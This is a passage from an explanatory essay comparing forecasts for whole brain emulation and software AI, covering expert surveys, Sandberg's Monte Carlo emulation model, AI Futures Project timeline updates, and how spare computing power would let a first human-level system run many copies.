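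AI Impacts had asked a larger group of machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016. Treated in the same way, their 107 usable answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020, compared with 372 years for Hanson's group. In addition, 67 percent of the researchers said that progress was accelerating. Hanson replied that this group had less experience. The median did rise sharply with experience, from 24 years for people with under ten years in their field to 86 for those with at least ten and 142 for those with at least twenty, though only eight people were in the last group.

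Hanson's explanation is that veterans have seen more obstacles. When a program does something impressive, they can list the simplifications that made its task easy. Another is that veterans' answers average the slow years with the fast ones, while newcomers have seen only the fast ones. Both could be true, but if progress was accelerating, the newcomers' answers would be a better guide to its pace in 2016.

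The larger difficulty is that nobody has a scale for measuring what percentage of the distance to human-level ability a field has covered, and Hanson's calculation works only if equal steps on that scale take equal times. Suppose that success requires a certain amount of computing power, and that the amount available doubles every two years. After twenty years of work, a field might have one thirty-second of what it needs, or about 3 percent. Hanson's method would predict another 620 years, but the field would need only five more doublings, which would take ten years.

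Carl Shulman has made this objection using the historical growth of computing. Computing power grew enormously during the twenty years that Hanson's experts described, so extending their rate of progress for 372 years means extending that growth too. The price of computing had been falling tenfold about every 7.7 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 10⁴⁸ times as much computing after 372 years, which is more than physics allows. Evolution produced human brains with far less computation than this would supply, so software AI is very unlikely to require so much. Shulman concludes that the progress experts perceive must speed up as computing power approaches the amount required.

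Evolution gives another reason to expect most of the visible progress near the end. It took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to apes, and only a few million more to get to people. Hanson thinks that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, without a great change in its design. If so, a mind can be a few modest improvements short of human level and still look very far from it. The survey is a useful record of how experienced researchers saw their fields in the 2010s, but their answers give little support to the conclusion that human-level AI is centuries away.

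### Birds and aeroplanes

The main argument that software AI will arrive first is that the neuroscience needed for emulation would also help people build software AI. The Wright brothers watched how birds kept their balance and used the idea in a machine with fixed wings and a propeller. More than a century later, nobody has built an artificial bird that can moult, lay eggs and migrate. Similarly, researchers who discovered how the brain learns could use its method in software long before they could reproduce a particular brain.

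Byrnes makes this more precise with a theory that some parts of the brain, including the cortex (its folded outer layer), run large-scale learning algorithms. On this theory, a person's wiring stores what those algorithms have learned over a lifetime. A company making brain-like AI would need the algorithms but could train them on new data, while emulating someone would also require that person's wiring and much else. Brain-like AI therefore requires less, and its makers could substitute ordinary software for any part of the brain they hadn't worked out.

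The standard reply is that a scan might be usable before anyone understands it. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, a page from Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, reports a discussion between Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg. They concluded that emulation needn't depend on understanding the brain's algorithms, and that findings from emulation research might not help AI research much.

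This reply is hard to defend when it comes to learning. If a laboratory found the rules by which synapses change and used them in an emulation without knowing why they work, an AI company could try the same rules in an artificial network without understanding them either. It could test thousands of variations in the time an emulation team takes to check one brain. Nobody knows whether the rules would work without the brain's own wiring. If they didn't, emulation would keep its advantage.

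Byrnes describes how the two routes could arrive at nearly the same time. If researchers mapped a human connectome before they understood the cortex, they would already have the map when they did understand it. With secrecy and luck, there might even be a few years with emulations and no other human-level AI. The emulation could still be delayed if its makers needed data that the scan had missed, or if they couldn't translate the person's memories into the form in which the algorithms run best on a chip. A mind that had learned to control one body might also need time to adapt to another.

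So far, AI has taken little from neuroscience. The LessWrong memo lists twenty major advances in neural networks, of which only two clearly drew on brain research: the original idea of the network and a design for recognising images. This weakens the birds-and-aeroplanes argument as an account of how software AI has advanced. But it doesn't help the case for emulation first, because it means that software could advance without further progress in neuroscience.

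Investors are now betting that AI developers can learn more from the brain. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish is developing brain-inspired models that should need much less electricity than today's language models. It reportedly raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. That is many times what the world spends on emulation in a year, and the money will go towards software.

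### Paying for the work, and running the result

Software AI can earn money long before it matches a person. A program that only translates menus is worth paying for, and the income can help fund a better one. A partly working emulation would have few buyers, because a model of a human brain that went wrong after thirty seconds could not do a job, and existing chatbots could already do most of what it could do. Hanson, too, has called emulation an all-or-nothing technology.

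Brain research has other customers, especially in medicine, but they pay for only some of it. Byrnes notes that researchers have plenty of data on the hypothalamus circuits that control hunger, because those circuits matter for obesity, and much less on the many other circuits there. A government could fund the rest, as governments fund telescopes that will never make money. So a lack of sales doesn't rule out emulation, but the work depends on a few funders, while software AI has customers at every stage.

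Software AI also doesn't need to copy the brain's inefficiencies. The brain is made of living cells, which send signals slowly and need constant feeding, and much of its activity keeps the body running rather than solving problems. An emulation must reproduce much of this to be faithful. The memo cites a central estimate that matching the brain's useful work by the best available method would take 10¹⁵ operations per second, about a ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁹ needed for the simplified biological models described earlier. At the memo's figure of 20,000 chips, an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

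The brain is efficient in some respects. Flourish says that a high-end graphics chip uses about thirty times more energy than a brain to process information. Hanson has also argued that the brain's software is unusually well integrated, whereas human programmers divide their work into separate modules, which are quicker to build but age badly. Once an emulation worked, engineers could look for parts to simplify.

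These replies have some force, but they mostly concern which kind of mind would be more useful once both existed. Emulation could arrive first even if it were extremely expensive to run. High running costs could delay it mainly by discouraging investors, who have little reason to spend billions on a worker that costs 200 times the going rate.

### Whether to promote emulation research

Some people have wanted emulation to come first because they thought it would be safer. An emulated person would start with human values, while software AI might pursue goals its makers never intended. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer start. The Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) asked whether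 researchers could speed up emulation enough to lower the risk from software AI.

Salamon illustrated the benefit with the atomic bomb. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build one. If a project with a similar lead had emulations running a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safe AI. This figure depends heavily on the assumed speed. The LessWrong memo estimates that with present connections between chips, an emulation could run at most about five times faster than a person, so a four-year lead would give about twenty years of thinking time at most.

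The hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience that Salamon said emulation requires would also speed up brain-like AI. Funding meant to make emulation arrive first could therefore speed up brain-like AI more than emulation. Salamon was unsure which effect would be larger, and recommended only that people investigate the question.

Some opponents have concluded that emulation research is harmful on balance. They believe that software AI would probably kill everyone if it arrived soon, and they accept that a faithful emulation might help prevent this. But they object that a project would first produce many partial results, such as an accurate account of how one region of the brain learns, and that AI companies have more staff and money to use these than an emulation laboratory does. If the project then stalled halfway, the world would get AI sooner and have no emulation to make it safer. The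 team might try to fill the gaps with machine learning, but that would tend to make the system more capable without making it more human.

Secrecy could in principle prevent the leak, but it would be hard to maintain in a project that needs thousands of workers. It would also conflict with a different safety argument from Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), who tentatively favour developing emulation in the open, with published methods and free software, provided the computers running emulations can be made secure. AI companies would also have access to those published methods.

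Byrnes shares much of the opponents' worry but makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring. In the cortex, a map mainly records what an animal has learned and gives only indirect clues about how it learns, so Byrnes expects it to help AI companies only slightly. A map would reveal much more about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes thinks produce innate drives such as the social instincts. That knowledge could help people design AI that cares about others. The distinction seems sound, but the exception covers only mapping, and anyone who wants a working emulation must also study learning.

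There is also an estimate that the whole effect is tiny. The LessWrong memo considers an extra $100 million for emulation research. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

Software AI would arrive less than a day sooner, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The same money would bring emulation forward by about nine days at most.

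The 3 percent estimate is based mostly on the past, when neuroscience contributed little. Opponents of emulation research expect this to change, because researchers close to emulating a brain would know things about learning that nobody knows today. The memo accounts for this by including a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI researchers five years. That raises neuroscience's share to 10 percent and the result to about two and a half days.

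Both sides could be right, because they are discussing projects of different sizes. A grant of $100 million would probably change little for either route. The opponents are warning about an effort large enough to produce a working emulation, which would cost billions and would have to solve the problem of learning first. Scaling up the estimated effect of the smaller grant to match that budget would not capture the risk.

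## Forecasts for each route, and how they have fared

Most forecasts for emulation give dates in the second half of this century or later. Most software AI forecasts revised in 2026 give dates within about ten years. The gap is wide enough that an error of a decade would not change which comes first. But the forecasts predict different milestones, and all of them depend heavily on personal judgement.

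### Sandberg's model

The most explicit forecast for emulation comes from a short computer program. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a good enough scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Nobody knows when these will be ready, so the program draws each one at random from a range that Sandberg thought reasonable, works out the resulting date, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run has six steps:

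1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. Most draws fall near the level of each neuron's detailed electrical behaviour, but some are coarser and some go down to molecules. The level determines how much computing power the project must buy.
2. Draw a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future for the price of computing. The program takes a random sample of past prices and fits an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough computing power.
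4. Draw a year within the next thirty when serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
5. Add the time needed to develop the scanner, typically about ten years.
6. Add the time needed for the neuroscience, counting from the same starting year but with a much wider spread (a standard deviation of 30 years).

Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

arrival = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

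Suppose that in one run research starts in 2024, the scanner takes 11 years and the neuroscience takes 34. Scanning is ready in 2035 and neuroscience in 2058. If hardware is ready in 2049, emulation arrives in 2058 because neuroscience is the limiting factor. A breakthrough in scanning would not change that date.

Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and only 2.4 percent had it before 2040. In 20 percent of all runs, computing power levelled off too soon and emulation never arrived. Including those runs lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50 percent to about 40 percent. Sandberg warned against treating the 20 percent as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation will never happen.

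Sandberg also ran the model with a different set of past prices, and with a simple exponential curve that never levels off:

| Computing trend | Median arrival | Middle half of dates | Last factor to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | hardware 56%, scanning 8%, neuroscience 35% |
| S-curve, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | hardware 32%, scanning 17%, neuroscience 51% |
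| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | usually hardware |

The older data barely moved the median, but the share of runs that never reached emulation rose to 51 percent. The exponential curve gave a much later date because it followed the slow long-run trend in prices and missed the faster improvement after 2000. So the same guesses about the brain can give dates half a century apart, depending on the curve fitted to past computer prices.

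Sandberg advised taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses". The guess about neuroscience is the weakest. Sandberg doubted that anyone could estimate how fast the field will progress, because researchers will learn what kind of problem they face only after doing much of the work.

It is too early to check the arrival dates, but hardware now looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2014. If fairly simple model neurons are good enough, a large AI data centre could probably run a human-scale model. That makes neuroscience the likelier bottleneck, and Sandberg pointed out that in that case the field could seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly. There would be less warning than with a hardware limit, where people would see emulated mice years before an emulated human.

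### Later dates for emulation

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly, larval fish or similarly small animal within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human estimate is lower than the $100 billion Schons gives for a first human wiring map alone, but the wiring map figure assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage. Schons allows for costs ten times higher, and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which could push the human date to the 2090s.

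A survey of neuroscientists produced much later dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 of them in late 2024 how the brain stores memories, and then when someone would emulate three species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
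| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey's dates differ from Schons's partly because the survey asked for a copy that behaves indistinguishably from the particular brain it came from, while Schons's human date is for a generic brain. That doesn't explain why the neuroscientists put a worm emulation at 2045, when Schons hopes for a fly or a fish by the early 2030s. Schons leads an emulation project and has long looked for ways to make emulation work, which may encourage optimism. Most of the neuroscientists work on other things and may not follow the recent fall in mapping costs.

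The survey has weaknesses too. Only 7 percent of the people invited from a large neuroscience conference replied, along with 12 percent of a smaller group of memory specialists. But the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to reply. Respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so the human median is only approximate. Only about one in ten respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10 percent.

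### Dates for software AI

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. It revises its forecasts every few months, and defines three targets:

- An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
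- A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

The last of these goes beyond AGI as most people define it. The other two concern only the work of an AI company, so either could arrive while AI is still bad at other jobs.

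In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had three methods for forecasting a date, based on company revenue, the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish, and how much AI speeds up programmers.

The calculation for programmers is simple. Call the speed-up *u*, so that *u* = 1 means AI gives no help, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to *u* = 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

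log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028. The other two methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so they were not fully independent. His colleague Brendan Halstead estimated only a 60 percent chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030, and an 80 percent chance by January 2035.

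Less than three months later, the group changed its view sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They agreed that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic much more than they had expected. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 percent.

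This is the most recent of the detailed forecasts, but it rests on a narrow base of evidence. The group published it quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, METR said that the public version of its findings left out most of the evidence that best supported its main conclusions. The group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, but extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. The group changed its forecast this much in three months, so it could change it again.

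Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review recorded in July 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin's expected date for the same milestone had moved about a year closer since January. Wiblin now considered it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

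Wiblin gave several reasons why it might take that long. Nobody knows how many different skills an AI needs before it can do AI research alone, and present systems may lack an essential one, such as original insight. Companies train AI mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and this may not improve its performance on open-ended work much. AI companies will also be buying a large share of the world's chips by 2030, so they won't be able to expand as quickly after that.

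Small changes in a question can also shift the answers by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) cites, the median date for AI that could do all tasks was 2047, but the date for automating all occupations was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, and some of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. Wording could also have affected the neuroscientists' dates for emulation.

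### How the forecasts have done so far

Most forecasts of software AI progress that can now be checked were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

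The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which Todd had given a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd also forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, would be 32 percent at the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September. Wiblin's July review, which said that AI had achieved less in mathematics than one might have expected, was also soon out of date.

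*AI 2027* has been among the more accurate forecasts, though it had seemed extreme to many readers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The scenario has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, it would arrive about a year later.

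Ajeya Cotra forecast AI progress by estimating how much computing power it would take to match a brain. A comment on a repost of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a likely explanation for why that forecast missed. Cotra was about right on spending and chip prices, but expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year when they improved by 200 percent. Over five years, the expected rate would make an algorithm 3.7 times as efficient, and the actual rate would make it 243 times as efficient. Sandberg's model of emulation has a similar weakness, because its hardware trend comes from data but its estimate for the neuroscience is a guess that could be wrong in either direction.

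Todd's scores don't show that AGI itself will arrive early. Most of the questions concerned benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to measure, and AI improves fastest on tasks that a computer can mark. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right.

### Hanson's remaining defence

Robin Hanson's argument depends on those missing economic effects. His *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, gave a median date of about 2150 for AI that matches most people in every intellectual field. He was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He also thought emulation was slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

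Hanson has a bet with Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, on whether emulations or other kinds of AI will matter more. That is a separate question from which comes first, since emulations could arrive second and still matter more.

He had left physics for AI research in the 1980s because of some dramatic demonstrations, and later concluded that similar ones had appeared in every decade since 1950. He therefore preferred to look at how income is divided. Far more goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI. He argued that people need not worry about AI displacing them until its share is high.

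The level of AI revenue still supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of about $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd. That is less than 0.1% of the world economy, which exceeds $100 trillion. A system that could replace most workers ought to earn far more.

There is also direct evidence that AI struggles with whole jobs. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm whose AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but also ordered 120 eggs though the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On a new test of month-long office projects, the best system completed everything in about 3 percent of cases. Many cafés with human managers fail too, and AI has improved since the summer, but solving a famous equation is clearly a different skill from running a small business.

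Hanson also said that AI's share of pay was rising very slowly, which is no longer true. Wiblin calculated that the combined revenue of the two companies had grown at an annualized rate of 700 percent over the previous six months. Growth can't continue at that rate for long, but a share can go from tiny to large within a few years, so today's low share is weak evidence that it will still be low in the 2030s.

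Businesses may also be slow to adopt AI that could already do the work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander predicts that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If so, AI's share of pay would still be modest when AGI arrived. Hanson's best remaining point is that nobody has yet shown an AI that can replace most labour. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of AGI in 2027, but weak evidence for a date of 2150 or for emulation coming first.

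### Emulation built with AGI's help

If AGI came first, it could help to build emulations. It could take over the proofreading of brain maps and design better experiments almost at once. The rest of the work is physical, and most of it has to happen in order:

1. Researchers need the rules by which neurons learn. Growing neurons in dishes takes one to three months before each round of experiments can begin.
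2. They would then want to scan and emulate at least one mouse. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the method missed something important in a human volunteer, they could not go back for it. A cycle of testing and correction might take two months, and they would probably need several.
3. The human scan needs several weeks of chemical preparation, then about a year of imaging if the project has all 16,000 microscopes. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year, so somebody would have to expand production while the earlier steps were under way.

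The whole sequence would take roughly six months if everything works the first time and the team spends around $10 billion on equipment. It would probably take more than a year, and longer still if the team tests monkeys before people. These estimates are uncertain because nobody has done any of these steps on that scale.

A very capable AI might find shortcuts, such as simulating the chemistry of a synapse instead of growing neurons, although with present methods each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Avoiding the need to slice the brain would be harder, because it may be physically impossible to get that much data out of a living brain without damaging the tissue. Schons, too, doubts that AI would speed the work up dramatically, because the work has dozens of steps that depend on one another and on manual skills that take people years to learn.

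This makes the order in which AGI and emulation arrive more certain than the gap between them. If AGI came in 2030 and its owners wanted an emulation, they might have one a year or two later, which would be decades ahead of Sandberg's median date but still after AGI.

Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that AI will take less than a year to go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to clearly surpassing the greatest human experts in 90 percent of fields. If so, superhuman AI would probably exist before the first emulation, even if work on the emulation started as soon as AI could do those jobs.

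### What could reverse the order

A long halt to AI development is the clearest way for emulation to come first. The AI Futures Project assumes in all its dates that nobody deliberately slows development, yet Lifland and colleagues urge the industry to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement. According to Wiblin, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for ways to manage the speed of development.

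For emulation to come first, a halt to AI development that began now would have to last until the late 2040s on Schons's dates, or for 38 years on Sandberg's median. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of lasting twenty years. The halt might not need to be as long if researchers could still use existing AI to study the brain. But a limit on large computing clusters could also block emulations, since each might need about 20,000 chips.

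Without a halt, emulation could come first only if software AI stalled for one of the reasons Wiblin gives and emulation attracted far more money than it does now. A sudden breakthrough in neuroscience could help, but AI companies could use the same discovery. Only 2.4 percent of Sandberg's successful runs had emulation before 2040, so if AGI arrives by then, emulation is very unlikely to have come first. Almost all of emulation's chance of coming first depends on software AI taking much longer than most forecasters now expect.

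## How spare computing power would change the speed of events

Computing power keeps getting cheaper while researchers search for the ideas behind human-level AI. The first project to succeed might be able to run one copy of its system or a million, and how long the world has to react could depend on that number. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* says the term "hardware overhang" usually refers to a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software.

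### The argument from 2010

Shulman and Sandberg started from an argument that several earlier forecasters had made, including Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff. *Why early singularities are softer* sets it out with example dates:

1. Computers as powerful as a human brain will be cheap by about 2040.
2. Within 30 years of that, someone will have built human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, which therefore comes by 2070.

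Critics usually attack the second step, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg found that better hardware had improved AI in areas such as chess and computer vision, but that better software had often helped more. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights that have to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten, since many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have given results.

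Shulman and Sandberg then asked what would follow if hardware arrived last, and what would follow if insight did.

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, researchers already know what to build and are waiting for a machine that can run it. Some project will buy that machine as soon as it can, spending nearly all its money. It won't be able to afford a machine for a second copy, so further growth will depend on better hardware.

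If the last thing needed for software AI is a conceptual insight, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving while researchers are stuck. When someone finds the insight, the same budget pays for many copies of the AI at once, or for faster or larger ones, so the change is sudden.

The transition should therefore be gradual if AI arrives early and sharp if it arrives late. The blog post adds that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. It also says a sharp one would be dangerous, because few people would be prepared after decades of disappointment and the leading project would be tempted to neglect safety to stay ahead.

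### One budget, two arrival dates

Suppose a project has $100 million to spend on computing, and the cost of computing halves every two years. Call the moment when $100 million buys exactly one human-level system "parity". The number of copies the project can run is then

copies = 2^(years since parity / 2).

| | Software arrives at parity | Software arrives 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one copy on arrival | $100 million | about $98,000 |
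| Copies on the first day | 1 | 1,024 |
| Copies two years after arrival | 2 | 2,048 |
| Copies 20 years after arrival | 1,024 | about 1 million |

The number of copies doubles at the same pace in both columns, but the early project takes 20 years to reach 1,024 copies, while the late one starts with that many. A successful project could probably raise more money, which would reduce the contrast a little. With ten times the budget, the early project would start with 10 copies and the late one with 10,240.

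The calculation assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper after parity and that the software needs a fixed amount of hardware. If prices stopped falling, the late project would also start with one copy. And with plenty of spare hardware, researchers might find a wasteful way to reach human level before an efficient one. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post, suggests, for example, that many weaker systems working together might reach human level early but need more hardware per system, which would use up part of the overhang.

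### Spare hardware and emulations

The same reasoning applies to emulation, with scanning or neuroscience taking the place of insight. In Sandberg's 2014 model, overshoot is the number of emulations that $1 million of computing can run when emulation first becomes possible. An emulation starts to compete with a human worker when the computing to run it costs roughly $1 million.

In runs where hardware arrived last, the overshoot was between 0.001 and 1. It could not be higher, because a project with between $1 million and $1 billion had only just managed to buy one emulation. In runs where scanning or neuroscience arrived last, the overshoot was most often below 1,000, but it reached several billion in the top quarter of cases and 10¹⁶ in the top tenth. The most extreme results came from runs in which the brain proved unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came after computing prices had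 fallen for a long time. Sandberg was unsure how plausible these results were. The model also leaves out the cost of electricity.

If the neuroscience were finished today, hardware would be the limit. The LessWrong memo's central estimate was 20,000 H100 chips for one emulation. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, puts the full cost of owning the hardware at about $20,000 per chip in 2026. One emulation would therefore need $400 million of hardware, an overshoot of 1/400. Dean expects a dollar to buy about 1.4 times as much computing each year, so the cost would halve roughly every two years, as in the example above. At that pace, $1 million would buy a whole emulation in about 18 years, and around 900 of them by 2064, Sandberg's median arrival date. Nobody can be confident that prices will fall so steadily for 38 years.

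Sandberg's results also weaken the link between late arrivals and sharp ones. In the main version of the model, runs limited by scanning or neuroscience tended to finish earlier than runs limited by hardware, so the sharp arrivals often came first. The slow exponential version has a median date of 2115 and gives only mild overshoots, a late and gradual arrival of the kind the 2010 post described as hard to defend. Sharpness depends on how long the hardware has been ready before the last missing piece arrives, so the date is only a rough guide to it.

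### AI at the limit of what firms can afford

Software AI since 2020 resembles the case where hardware comes last, except that companies could at first have spent more on computing. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of computing. If a dollar buys only 1.4 times as much each year, most of that growth must come from higher spending or longer training runs. When training runs cost tens of millions of dollars, the largest technology companies could easily have paid for bigger ones. Companies have since used up much of that slack. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, by Epoch AI's account, while its revenue was $4.5 billion.

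AI companies have few idle chips. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped its Sora video model partly to free computing power, and that Anthropic began metering use at peak hours. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

Even so, growth from this starting point could be much faster than Shulman and Sandberg expected. They thought an early explosion would begin at about the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend of computing getting cheaper. But AI models also become cheaper to run as their software improves. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, the early project in the example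 would go from one copy to 1,024 in just over three years instead of 20.

### Why training machines can run many copies

The 2010 argument also assumed that a project with just enough hardware to create a human-level system could run only one copy of it. This assumption is wrong for neural networks, because training one takes far more computing power than running a copy.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each adjustable number the model uses. Learning from a token takes about six: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For a model that uses *N* numbers per token and trains on *D* tokens,

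training = 6 × N × D operations

running = 2 × N operations per token.

Dividing the computing used to train a model by the computing needed to generate one token gives 3 × *D*, or three times the number of tokens the model was trained on. The computing used for training could therefore generate that many tokens, regardless of the model's size.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the figures needed to estimate how many tokens a model could write with the computation used to train it. The larger model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 10²⁵ operations, and it needs about 10¹¹ to write each token. The same amount of computation as the training run could produce about 100 trillion tokens.

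Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* offers two ways to turn tokens into workers. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. AI may need more for the same work. On programming tasks that take people an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which makes 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. If DeepSeek's training run took 90 days (an assumption for this example), the same machines could then run:

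| Tokens needed for one day's work | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| 240,000 | 4.6 million |
| 800,000 | 1.4 million |
| 8 million | 140,000 |

These numbers are too high, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Dean assumes training achieves 40 percent of a chip's top speed, while Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 percent for running a model. Correcting for this leaves between an eighth and three quarters of each figure, so the lowest figure becomes about 17,000. That is still more than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI estimates work at the leading AI companies.

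Other methods give similar estimates. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* calculates that the 24,000 chips used to train a version of Meta's Llama 3 could run 1.2 million copies of it. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI was using to serve customers in 2025 could run 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million. All these workers can do only what present models can do, but the ratio should be similar for a human-level system trained in the same way.

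### How sharp an early arrival would be

The first human-level software would thus probably start with many copies, even if it arrived early. Those copies may or may not accelerate research, but their number alone removes much of the reason to expect an early arrival to be gradual.

Trained models would bring a less sudden change than Shulman and Sandberg's late scenario, because the same machines would already have been running a slightly weaker model in similar numbers. In that scenario, the world goes from no useful AI to thousands of human-level systems. With trained models, it might go from a million systems that can do most of a job to a million that can do all of it. That could still be a large change, since an employer has to keep a supervisor for a system that gets stuck once a day but can dismiss the supervisor when the system no longer gets stuck. But people would have had some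 practice with the earlier models.

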